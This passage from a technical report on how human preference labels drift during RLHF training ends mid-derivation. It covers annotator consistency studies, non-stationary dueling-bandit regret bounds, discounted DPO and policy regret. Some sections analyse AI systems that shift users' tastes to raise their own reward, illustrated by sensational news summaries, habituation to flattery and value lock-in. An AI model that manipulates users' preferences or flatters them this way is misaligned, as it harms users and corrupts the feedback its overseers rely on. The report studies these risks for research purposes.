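If a person prefers y with a constant probability of 0.8, two of their answers to the same question agree 68 per cent of the time, by the same formula as for two annotators. A fixed preference model would therefore produce exactly the agreement rate found in the chat experiment.

The kidney figures look lower partly because they measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, rather than how often two of their answers differ. If someone gives their usual answer with a constant probability of 0.8, about 20 per cent of their answers depart from it, but two answers picked at random differ 32 per cent of the time. The table converts both studies to the same measure, treating all participants as alike and counting ties in the chat experiment as changes.

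| Judgments | Two answers differ | Constant probability that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, steadiest scenario | 11% | 0.94 |
| Keswani and colleagues, least steady scenario | 32% | 0.80 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, first answer "much better" | 26% | 0.85 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, first answer "slightly better" | 41% | 0.71 |

The differences between the rows also fit a fixed model. Under Bradley-Terry, people should contradict themselves more often on pairs with a small reward gap. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern when they measured difficulty by the gap between a participant's estimated scores for the two patients. Participants were also less consistent if they took longer to decide or gave weight to more features. They conclude that instability is "not just 'random noise'", since it depends on how people think about a scenario. That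 is a fair point about psychology, but chance variation around a constant probability would produce the same link with difficulty.

Some other results aren't evidence that participants' tastes changed. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to each feature and added up the squared changes in these weights between sessions. The total rose strongly over time for the least stable participants. But a running total of squares can never fall, and weights estimated from 60 answers would vary between sessions even if the participant's taste stayed the same.

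The measure of steadiness also ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times gets the same score as one who switches between them at random, even though the first pattern would be good evidence of a change of mind.

One way to separate drift from chance is to compare repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Let p₁ be a person's probability of preferring y in the first session and p₂ the probability in the second. Two answers from different sessions then disagree more often than two from the same session, by

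extra disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

where the rate within sessions is the average of the two sessions. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, answers within a session differ 40 per cent of the time and answers across sessions 44 per cent. The kidney experiment has repeats of both kinds, but its measure of steadiness combines them. Even a drift this large is hard to see in agreement rates, because it takes about 1,200 repeats of each kind for a difference of four points to reach two standard errors.

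A drift that everyone shares is much easier to detect. If the share of annotators who prefer y falls from 0.8 to 0.6, about 40 labels on the pair from each period are enough for the drop to equal two standard errors. Developers could keep a small set of fixed pairs, mix them in with new ones throughout training and track how often each response wins. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest adding small sets of repeated items to check annotation quality.

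If the developer draws a new annotator for each label, the shared component is also what matters for the theorems. Suppose half the annotators move from 0.8 to 0.6 on a pair and the other half move from 0.6 to 0.8. Every annotator has changed, but the population preference stays at 0.7, so constancy still holds.

### Findings that do point to change

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They used the models from two sessions to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Random variation in the answers would make any two models differ, but it would affect sessions ten days apart no more than sessions two days apart.

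The effect was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12, so the time between sessions accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in ranks. The correlation also combines all participants, and people who leave longer gaps between sessions may be less careful in general. This would produce some correlation even if no one's preferences changed.

A second test compares each participant's answers with their own earlier ones. The researchers trained a model on one session and measured its errors on each later batch of ten choices. For the 153 participants below the median on both kinds of stability, errors increased with the number of choices since training. This increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. The increase was smaller for the other participants.

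The growth in the model's error rate is the study's best evidence of drift, because constant noise would raise the rate but wouldn't make it grow. It doesn't show that participants adopted new values, since the model's errors would also increase if participants became more careless. That would still be drift for the purposes of a regret proof, because the probability of a given label would have changed.

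A change in one direction across many people is also hard to attribute to chance. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for manipulation and other forms of social influence in dialogues. Each annotated 30 texts in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week. The psychologists and communication experts among them listed an average of 2.28 consequences per text the first time and 3.27 the second. The teachers, parents and adolescents hardly changed on this measure.

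The content of the answers also shifted. Between the two descriptions of consequences, 335 changes went from definite outcomes towards possible ones, and only 74 went the other way. Random variation would have produced roughly equal numbers. A language model did the initial coding with the order of the descriptions hidden, and experts checked the results.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these changes as growing competence. After the first week, the organizers held a session to answer questions about the task, which may have caused part of the shift. They didn't use any of the texts as examples, but clearer instructions can change answers too. The average time per text also fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, which could reflect practice or less effort.

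### How far the results carry over to chat responses

The kidney experiment asked people without medical training to weigh lives against each other, probably for the first time. Many comparisons of chat responses are easier, for instance when one response contains an obvious error, so preferences on those pairs should be more stable. But two long responses take more effort to compare than two lists of eight features, and annotators who skip parts of the text add random variation to the labels.

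The chat experiment suggests that the second consideration matters at least as much, since its participants contradicted themselves about as often as people given the hardest kidney choices. But a language model had selected the experiment's 15 pairs from 100 as those in which personal information changed the response most, and people may be unsure how much personalization they want. An ordinary data set has more pairs in which one response is clearly better.

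The kidney results are therefore a plausible guide to how noisy labels are, but a much weaker guide to how much preferences drift. The chat experiment repeated questions only once, after three days, so its data can't be used to separate drift from noise. None of these results show how fast preferences between chat responses change over the months of a training project. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but their data end after two weeks.

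Harm ratings are further removed from pairwise comparisons, because annotators score one prompt at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who rates the same prompts near the top of the scale on Monday and near the middle on Friday will look inconsistent, even if they would rank any two of those prompts the same way on both days.

### When people have no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not record an existing preference. They distinguish four cases. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact results from a misread question or a confusing task. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. To tell these apart, they recommend repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing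 the order of the options and asking about related cases. None of these checks identifies an annotator who consistently misunderstands the criterion.

The researchers applied the first check to PRISM. They found 683 cases in which the same person rated nearly identical prompts and responses, and in 20 per cent of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined the 44 differing cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

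These 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so they can't show how often scores change. The researchers also distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether the content offered any basis for a preference, so inconsistent ratings of generic greetings were all classified as non-attitudes almost by definition. PRISM participants saw several models' replies to their opening message side by side, so a greeting may have scored low because a better reply appeared next to it.

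PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of the 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to the same request in more technical language.

Sensitivity to wording is a problem for measuring values, but it doesn't violate constancy. P* takes the exact text of the prompt as input, so it can assign different probabilities to two phrasings while staying the same from round to round.

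The assumption can also hold for many labels without a settled preference behind them, because the theorems do not require annotators to have a view before they see the pair. If people choose between two greetings by a mental coin toss, P* is 0.5 for that pair, and the labels reflect this accurately even though they are useless. If people form a preference on the spot, P* is the probability that they end up preferring y. The assumption fails only if the process changes, for example because a news story makes everyone think about safety when they read a question about medicine.

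Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts can be treated as having a weak preference for A. But they object that this reading also covers people who have no preference and people who respond to features that a model should not learn, such as the order of presentation. They question whether P* is worth learning, which the regret theorems assume.

### Labels that depend on earlier labels

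Accuracy requires the expected label to equal P* whatever happened in earlier rounds. Fatigue can break this condition. For example, a tired annotator might normally prefer y with probability 0.7 but, in 20 per cent of cases, press the same button as last time without reading. The probability of a label for y then rises to 0.76 if that button now stands for y, and falls to 0.56 if it doesn't.

Showing the responses in random order removes most of the damage. The repeated button then selects y half the time, and the average probability is 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.66. The fitted reward gap is 0.66 instead of 0.85, but the responses are still ranked correctly. If the annotator gets more tired and repeats the button in 40 per cent of cases, the probability falls to 0.62 and the gap to 0.49. Growing fatigue therefore looks like a weakening preference, even though the annotator's taste hasn't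 changed.

Other effects of history don't average out so easily. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of research on how preferences form, describes experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Choosing a label can then create part of the preference the label is supposed to record. In a repeat test, this would make people look more consistent than they were at the start, so the agreement rates above may understate their initial uncertainty.

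The review also covers question order and the method of asking. People can prefer one option when they have to choose and another when they rate or price the two separately. In online learning, the current policy determines which pairs annotators see and in what sequence, so order effects would make the label probabilities depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. A proof that assumes every label is drawn from P* leaves out this dependence. Assigning pairs to annotators at random reduces the problem, because each label then follows a different history of earlier pairs, but it doesn't help if all annotators have seen the same shift in the model's style.

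### Preferences that the system changes

Users of a deployed model can change in more lasting ways. Micah Carroll and colleagues formalized this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state of the world. In their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, the reward is R_θ(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and θ is the person's current preferences. An action can affect the next θ as well as the next state.

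For example, a user might value a careful news summary at 1 and a sensational one at 0.6. After ten days of sensational summaries, the user's taste changes and they value sensational ones at 2. Over 100 days, careful summaries earn a total reward of 100. Sensational ones earn 10 · 0.6 + 90 · 2 = 186 if we count each day by the user's taste that day, but only 60 by their original taste. A system that plans ahead to maximize the reported reward would change the user's taste, and the user's later labels would not show that anything had gone wrong.

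Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such cases and concluded that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. Static regret has the same difficulty because it compares the learner with the best policy for a single r*, and here r* depends on what the learner did.

The algorithms in the regret theorems maximize the currently estimated reward in each round, so they do not plan for such gains, but they can still change users' preferences. If a policy happens to produce sensational summaries and users get used to them, later labels will favour sensational summaries and the next policy will produce more of them.

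Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem over how preferences develop. The aim would be to keep changes coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends the idea to whole populations with a mathematical model. Each user has values V, and the user's assistant keeps an estimate M of those values. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant's influence pulls V a fraction α of the way towards M, while experience pulls V a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that suit current conditions. The full model also includes other people's influence and random exploration.

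Without those two additions, the equations have a simple solution when conditions change at a constant speed v. The user's values then trail behind E by

(v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

With no assistant, the lag is v/w. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, it is three times that, because the assistant keeps pulling the user towards an outdated estimate of their values. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in. It would be easy to miss in preference labels, since users influenced by such an assistant would change their answers more slowly. Stable labels therefore don't always mean that the system has left people's preferences alone.

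The values of α and λ in this model are assumed rather than measured. Tomašev and colleagues support the general idea of influence with experiments on persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments show that language models can change opinions when they argue for something, but do not measure whether ordinary use of an assistant changes which responses people prefer.

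### Error or a change of mind

When a person answers the same question differently at a later time, one of the answers may be a mistake, or the person may have reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues report that 196 of their 404 participants gradually based their choices on fewer features, which fits either explanation. The participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers are a better guide to what they care about. Or they may have worked out over many choices which features matter to them, in which case their later answers are better.

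The choices alone do not show whether a changed answer is a mistake or a new view, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons. They suggest pointing out inconsistent answers to some participants, so that those people can correct a mistake or defend a new view. Even when someone has changed their mind after careful thought, the later answer is not necessarily the right target. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values.

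If annotators' preferences haven't changed, keeping old labels makes the majority more reliable. For example, if annotators prefer y with a constant probability of 0.6, the latest 100 labels on a pair will show a majority for the other response about 2 per cent of the time, while 1,000 labels will almost never do so. But if annotators have changed their minds, keeping all the old labels can make the model keep favouring a response that most of them no longer prefer.

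## Regret when preferences change during training

Static regret does not always measure the loss that outdated labels cause, so theorists use other benchmarks when preferences change. Each benchmark gives a different kind of guarantee.

### Why static regret misleads

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 beats arm 2 every time in the first half of training, and arm 2 beats arm 1 every time in the second half. The two arms are equally good over the whole period, so a learner that always chooses arm 1 has zero static regret, even though it chooses the worse arm in half the rounds.

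Dynamic regret replaces the fixed benchmark with the best arm of each round. Let Pₜ be the table of pairwise probabilities in round t, aₜ* its Condorcet winner, and aₜ and bₜ the two arms that the learner compares. Then

dynamic regret = sum over rounds of [ Pₜ(aₜ*, aₜ) + Pₜ(aₜ*, bₜ) − 1 ] / 2

In the example, the learner loses 1/2 in every round of the second half, so its dynamic regret is 250,000.

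No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences change without limit. If a fair coin decided in each round which of the two arms was better, any learner would pick the worse arm half the time on average, and its expected dynamic regret would also be 250,000. The theorems therefore bound regret in terms of how much the preferences change.

### Switches and total variation

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure change in two ways. One is the number of switches, S, meaning rounds in which the table differs from the one before. The other is the total variation, V, which is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any pairwise probability since the previous round. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm has a dynamic regret of order √(SKT) or V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), depending on how it is tuned.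 They prove matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case.

The table below gives both rates for K = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, with constants set to one. Percentages are relative to T.

| Change in preferences | S | V | √(SKT) | V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 complete reversals | 10 | 10 | 10,000 (1%) | 46,000 (4.6%) |
| 1,000 complete reversals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 215,000 (22%) |
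| One probability drifts steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 | about 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 3,200,000 | 16,000 (1.6%) |

With fixed preferences, √(KT) is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of the number of rounds. Regret can't exceed 1/2 per round, so the first rate gives no information above 25,000 switches, or one every 40 rounds. V is therefore the better measure for slow drift.

Both rates follow from simple strategies. If preferences stay fixed within each of S equally long stretches, a learner that starts over at the beginning of each stretch has a regret of about √(K·T/S) per stretch, for a total of about √(SKT). If preferences drift instead, the learner can restart every L rounds. Learning from scratch in each block then adds about T · √(K/L) to the total regret, and drift within the blocks adds about L · V. Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. In the last row of the table, the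 two terms are equal when L is about 40,000 rounds.

### How algorithms forget

Saha and Gupta's algorithm gradually reduces the influence of older feedback. Like the first algorithm of Dudík and colleagues, it runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other, and each copy receives a reward when its arm wins. Each copy gives every arm a weight that grows exponentially with the arm's estimated wins, and it mostly chooses arms with high weights.

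Without forgetting, an arm that has done badly for a long time needs just as long to recover. In the two-arm example, arm 2 falls behind by half a win per round, so it would need the entire second half to catch up. Saha and Gupta therefore add a fraction of the total weight, of order 1/T, to every arm's weight after each round, which limits how far any arm can fall behind. In a simplified version of the update, with exact win probabilities and a learning rate of 0.001, arm 2 catches up after roughly 10,000 rounds instead of 500,000.

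The right learning rate depends on S, which a developer would rarely know in advance. If S is unknown, the guarantee weakens to S · √(KT). This bound is about 32,000 for ten switches and more than three million for 1,000 switches.

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, removes this requirement. It compares random pairs from a set of active arms and drops an arm once another has outperformed it by enough over some interval. A dropped arm may later become the best one, so the algorithm schedules replays at random times that bring all arms back for a while. Once every arm has proved bad at some point since the last restart, the algorithm discards what it has learned and begins a new episode.

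ANACONDA's regret bound also uses a better measure of change, S_CW, which is the number of times the Condorcet winner changes. Suppose arm 1 always beats arms 2 and 3 with probability 0.55, while arms 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The preference table changes in every round, but arm 1 is always the Condorcet winner. The dynamic regret is of order √(S_CW · T), up to logarithms and factors that depend on K. The theorem assumes that every round has a Condorcet winner.

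### Which shifts matter, and when a learner can track them

A change of winner can be harmless if the old winner remains almost as good. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count a shift as significant only when every arm has fallen short of each round's winner by a total of at least √(K · length of the interval) over some interval since the last significant shift. With ten arms (K = 10), an arm reaches this threshold if its shortfall averages 0.1 per round over 1,000 rounds, or 0.01 over 100,000.

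Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a learner with K arms can achieve regret of order √(K·L·T) over T rounds, where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. They proved that having a Condorcet winner in every round is not enough to guarantee this. Even with three arms and no significant shifts, every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 in some case, which is 125,000 after a million rounds.

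In their construction, a coin toss in each round selects one of two preference tables. In the first, arm 1 always beats arm 3, while arm 1 beats arm 2 and arm 2 beats arm 3 only slightly more than half the time. The second table reverses all three results. Arm 2 is always close to the best arm, so a learner that always chose it would lose almost nothing. But averaged over the coin toss, each arm beats each other arm half the time, so the labels contain no information about which arm is safe.

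Such a table is plausible. If half of the annotators rank the arms 1, 3, 2 and the other half rank them 2, 1, 3, everyone prefers arm 1 to arm 3 and the other two comparisons are evenly split. The random reversals are less realistic. The result also depends on the benchmark, since a fixed preference model with a probability of 0.5 for every pair would produce exactly the same labels. Under that model, no learner has any regret. The loss of T/8 arises only because dynamic regret compares the learner with the winner after each coin toss.

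Suk and Agarwal prove that tracking is possible if each round has a ranking of the arms that satisfies two conditions. Suppose i ranks above j and j above k. The margin is again the winning probability minus one half.

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires the margin of i over k to be at least as large as both the margin of i over j and that of j over k.
- The stochastic triangle inequality requires the margin of i over k to be no larger than the sum of the other two.

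The construction above violates the second condition, because arm 1 beats arm 3 by 1/2 while the other two margins are tiny. A similar construction violates only the first. If both conditions hold, the algorithm achieves the desired rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing L, even if the ranking changes in every round.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. A larger reward gap gives a larger margin, and because the logistic curve flattens, the margin for two gaps combined is at most the sum of their separate margins. A scalar reward is more useful when preferences change than when they are fixed, because a learner can ignore insignificant shifts only if the preferences have this kind of structure. A mixed pool of annotators may lack it. With fixed preferences, the best possible regret rate is √(KT) whether or not the conditions hold.

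### Benchmarks for arbitrary sequences of preferences

A theorist can also drop every limit on change and return to a fixed benchmark. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, let the environment choose any sequence of tables in advance. They compare the learner with the arm that has the highest total Borda score over all rounds, where the opponent in each round is drawn uniformly from the other arms. Their algorithm's expected regret is at most

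6 · (K · log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

For ten arms and a million rounds, the upper bound on regret is about 171,000. The paper also proves a lower bound of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so only the constant and the logarithmic factor in the upper bound could be improved.

The exponent is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because estimating Borda scores can require showing poor responses. Two good responses may differ only in how often they beat a poor one, and the learner then has to compare them with the poor one to tell which is better. If it shows the poor response in N rounds, its regret is about N in those rounds and about T/√N in the rest, where it is still uncertain which response is better. The two amounts are equal when N is T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds out of a million.

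*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lower bound behind this slower rate holds even for a single unchanging table of preferences. It also extends the upper bound to a model in which each pair of responses has d known features whose weights may change in every round. Regret in this model is of order (d · log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With ten features and a million possible responses, this is about 52,000 after a million rounds, compared with a million at the rate without features. The features make the result more relevant to language models, although the theorem requires them to stay fixed and known.

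Regret can grow more slowly when measured against other benchmarks. Without the forgetting step, Saha and Gupta's algorithm has regret of order √(KT) against any fixed arm and against the von Neumann winner of the average table, for any sequence of tables. The first algorithm of Dudík and colleagues, which is impractical for language models, has regret of order √(K · T · log N) against the best of N policies that map prompts to responses, according to Saha and Gupta. With ten responses, a million policies and a million rounds, this expression is about 12,000.

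| Benchmark | Rate | What low regret means when preferences move |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with the highest total Borda score | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | No fixed arm would have done much better against random opponents over the whole run |
| Best fixed arm | √(KT) | No fixed arm would have beaten the learner's choices much more than half the time |
| Best of N fixed policies | √(K · T · log N) | The same, for policies that respond to the prompt |
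| Best arm of each round | √(SKT) | The learner's choices seldom lost clearly to the current favourite |

Under the fixed benchmarks, the best response is often a compromise. Suppose that in the first half of training, A beats B with probability 0.9, C also beats B with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.6. In the second half, A and B swap roles. C has the highest total Borda score and is the von Neumann winner of the average table, although it is not the best response in either half. A learner that always returns C has no static regret, but its dynamic regret is 0.1 per round.

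C is a sensible choice for a model that has to serve users from both periods, but not for one that serves only current users, where low regret against a fixed benchmark would be falsely reassuring. Saha and Gupta also bound dynamic regret measured by Borda scores, where the benchmark changes with the preferences. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves on their rate and criticizes their method for requiring the amount of change to be known.

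### Non-stationary DPO

The most developed method for language models discounts old labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward depends on time:

Pₜ(x, y, y′) = σ( r(x, y, t) − r(x, y′, t) )

Every label has a time stamp t, and the goal is a policy that suits the preferences at the current time T. The method fits a single reward function for time T and multiplies each label's loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. As in ordinary DPO, which is the case γ = 1, β times a difference of log-probability ratios then replaces the reward gap. With γ at 0.95, a label about 14 steps older than the newest has half its weight, and one 50 steps older has 8 per cent.

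The theorem covers policies that depend on d known features through a parameter vector θ. Let B be an upper bound on the total distance that the best θ travels over time, which the developer must know. With γ set to 1 − √( B / (d·T) ), the final policy's shortfall in reward at time T is of order

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the reference model's responses cover the features well and that every time step has a similar number of labels.

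For a given total drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods under fixed preferences. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, B and n both grow in proportion to the length of data collection. The bound then increases with n, so collecting labels for longer doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem with 20 labels at each of 100 time steps, in which the true parameter vector turned by 90 degrees during the middle third. The theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Discounting clearly outperformed ordinary DPO, and values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, though smaller values needed more training steps. A method that dropped labels outside a recent window eventually did about as well as discounting.

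They then trained a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters on three modified data sets. For each data set, they measured how often the trained policy's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in held-out pairs.

- In the first, preferences on survey questions moved gradually from answers typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method reached an accuracy of more than 60 per cent, while ordinary methods reached about 55. Adding the time step to the prompt instead made little difference.
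- In the second, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain time step and a different one supplied them afterwards. When the change came late and the two models disagreed on nearly all pairs, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and the discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When they disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.
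- In the third, labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. Under a gradual change, discounting raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

These experiments show that discounting works when the drift is strong, but most of the simulated changes were far larger than any measured in annotators. For the abrupt changes in the third data set, the researchers also calculated γ from the time of the change, which they knew but a developer would have to estimate.

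Discounting older labels wastes information if preferences are stable. With γ at 0.95 and 100 time steps, the weighted labels provide about as much statistical information as 39 steps of equally weighted ones. In a test without drift, the discounted method still matched ordinary DPO, perhaps because the data set was large enough that the lost information did not matter.

Son and colleagues learn from a fixed data set and deploy a policy that no longer changes. They expect the method to be easy to adapt to online learning, but their theorem does not cover that case. Because a discounted fit gives much weight only to recent labels, it retains some random error however long training lasts. In online learning, this error would add to the regret in every round, even after preferences had stopped changing.

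### No known bound for online language models under drift

There appears to be no published regret bound for a language model trained online while its annotators' preferences drift. In March 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* listed online methods that detect preference shifts as future research, and later work has covered only related problems.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) comes close to a regret bound for preferences that change during training. Its system summarizes product reviews for a user whose interest in aspects such as durability or price may change over time. The system updates its estimate of those interests after each summary, but the language model that writes the summaries stays frozen. The feedback is a score rather than a comparison, and the regret bound applies to a substitute loss calculated from that score, not to the user's satisfaction.

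Huang and colleagues' policy changes online, but the preferences follow a schedule set by the designers. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses dynamic regret to justify giving less weight to earlier turns, but it considers only changes within a single dialogue. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) compares several dynamic regret bounds for models with a changing parameter, all for numerical rewards rather than preference labels.

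The theorems for fixed preferences can still bound regret if the developer knows when preferences change. The developer can discard all labels at each change and restart the greedy algorithm of Wu, Yang and colleagues. The algorithm's regret bound then applies to each stretch between changes, so the total dynamic regret over S stretches is at most S times the original bound.

Unknown changes are harder to handle because the learner has to detect when a response it has stopped producing becomes popular again. ANACONDA does this by replaying arms from a short list. A language model would have to keep trying many kinds of unpopular response, each time giving users a response they are likely to dislike. The KL penalty helps a little because it keeps the probability of every response above zero. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the policy can still reduce a response's probability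 to about 1/22,000 of its value under the reference model, so the response may be sampled too rarely for a change to show up quickly in the labels.

### Policy regret

Dynamic regret still takes the sequence of preferences as given. If preferences respond to the learner, a different learner would have faced different preferences, so comparing two policies on the same sequence no longer shows which is better.

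A hypothetical user who gets used to flattery illustrates the problem. The user's satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1, depends on the current reply and on the style of most of the last ten replies.

| Style of most of the last ten replies | Satisfaction with a plain reply | Satisfaction with a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A learner that always flatters the user soon earns 0.5 per round. Because the user is now used to flattery, a plain reply in any given round would earn only 0.3, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But if it had given plain replies from the start, it would have earned 0.8 per round, or about 300,000 more over a million rounds.

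Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to measure this difference. They let the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions so far, fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ), where a loss of 1 minus the satisfaction would fit the example. The two notions of regret subtract different quantities from the learner's total loss:

- Ordinary regret subtracts the sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y), so the user reacts to the learner's actual history and only the current action is replaced by y.
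- Policy regret subtracts the sum of fₜ(y, …, y), so the user reacts to a history in which every action was y.

Arora and colleagues note that the first comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the learner's actions while the learner secretly takes others. An algorithm can also keep ordinary regret low by making every alternative look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. The example shows that it doesn't. Always giving plain replies is the better of the two constant strategies, but its ordinary regret is 0.1 per round because, in any single round, a flattering reply would have pleased the user more.

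No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment. Suppose every later loss is 1 if the first action is y, and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts with y with probability p has an expected loss of about p·T over T rounds, whatever it does later. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every later round.

A guarantee becomes possible if the environment's reaction depends only on the last m actions as well as the current one. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and pass only the batch's average loss to a standard bandit algorithm. Earlier actions then affect at most the first m rounds of each batch. If the standard algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

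τ · R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ

For a standard algorithm with regret of order √J, the best batch length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). In the flattery example, with m = 10 and batches of 350 rounds, the bound is about 87,000 after a million rounds, well below the 300,000 that the flattering learner loses.

The batches resemble deploying one policy for a while before updating it. They help only if people's reactions fade within a batch, so a lasting change of taste puts the problem closer to the impossible case. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes numerical losses. A preference label shows only which of two replies the user prefers now, not how satisfied they would have been with a different history. In the example, the user prefers the flattering reply whichever style they are used to, so comparisons alone would never reveal the advantage of plain replies.

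The definition of policy regret also doesn't specify which preferences should count. In the earlier news example, a system that always provided careful summaries would have a policy regret of 86 over 100 days if we score each day by the user's taste at the time, even though sensational summaries are worth less by the user's original taste.

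## Regret when labels deviate from the target by a limited total

A theorist can keep one target model P* throughout training and allow the labels to deviate from it, instead of letting the target change with the preferences. In round t, the judge prefers y to y′ with probability P*(x, y, y′) + Δₜ. The deviation Δₜ may depend on the pair, the round and everything that happened before. The deviation budget ω is an upper limit on the sum of |Δₜ| over all rounds. The fixed-preference assumption is the case ω = 0.

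A judge who misses the target by 0.01 in each of a million rounds has a total deviation of 10,000. A judge who is accurate in 99 per cent of those rounds and reverses a near-certain preference in the rest has about the same total. The tired annotator in the earlier example, whose probability of preferring y fell from 0.7 to 0.66, would reach 40,000 over a million rounds.

Lasting drift produces a larger total deviation. Suppose P* is 0.3 for a pair, and the judge's probability falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over a million showings. The total variation is only 0.4, but the deviations add up to 200,000. A deviation budget therefore suits rare or small errors better than lasting changes of taste.

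### Where deviations enter the fit

The following derivation is original to this report, though each step is standard. It uses a least-squares fit, which is easier to follow than maximum likelihood.

Write the label on past pair i as Lᵢ = P*ᵢ + Δᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is chance variation with an expected value of zero given the history. The algorithm selects the candidate P̂ with the smallest sum of squared differences from the labels. If P* is also a candidate, then

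sum of (P̂ᵢ − Lᵢ)² ≤ sum of (P*ᵢ − Lᵢ)²

Let eᵢ = P̂ᵢ − P*ᵢ be the error of the fit. Substituting the formula for Lᵢ and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

sum of eᵢ² ≤ 2 · (sum of eᵢ·εᵢ) + 2 · (sum of eᵢ·Δᵢ)

With accurate labels, only the first term on the right is present. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a quarter of the left-hand side plus 2·log(N·T/δ), for all N candidates and T rounds at once. The second term is new. It is a cross term, in which each deviation multiplies the error of the fit on the same pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

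2 · (sum of eᵢ·Δᵢ) ≤ 2 · √(sum of eᵢ²) · √(sum of Δᵢ²) ≤ ¼ · (sum of eᵢ²) + 4 · (sum of Δᵢ²)

Collecting the terms gives

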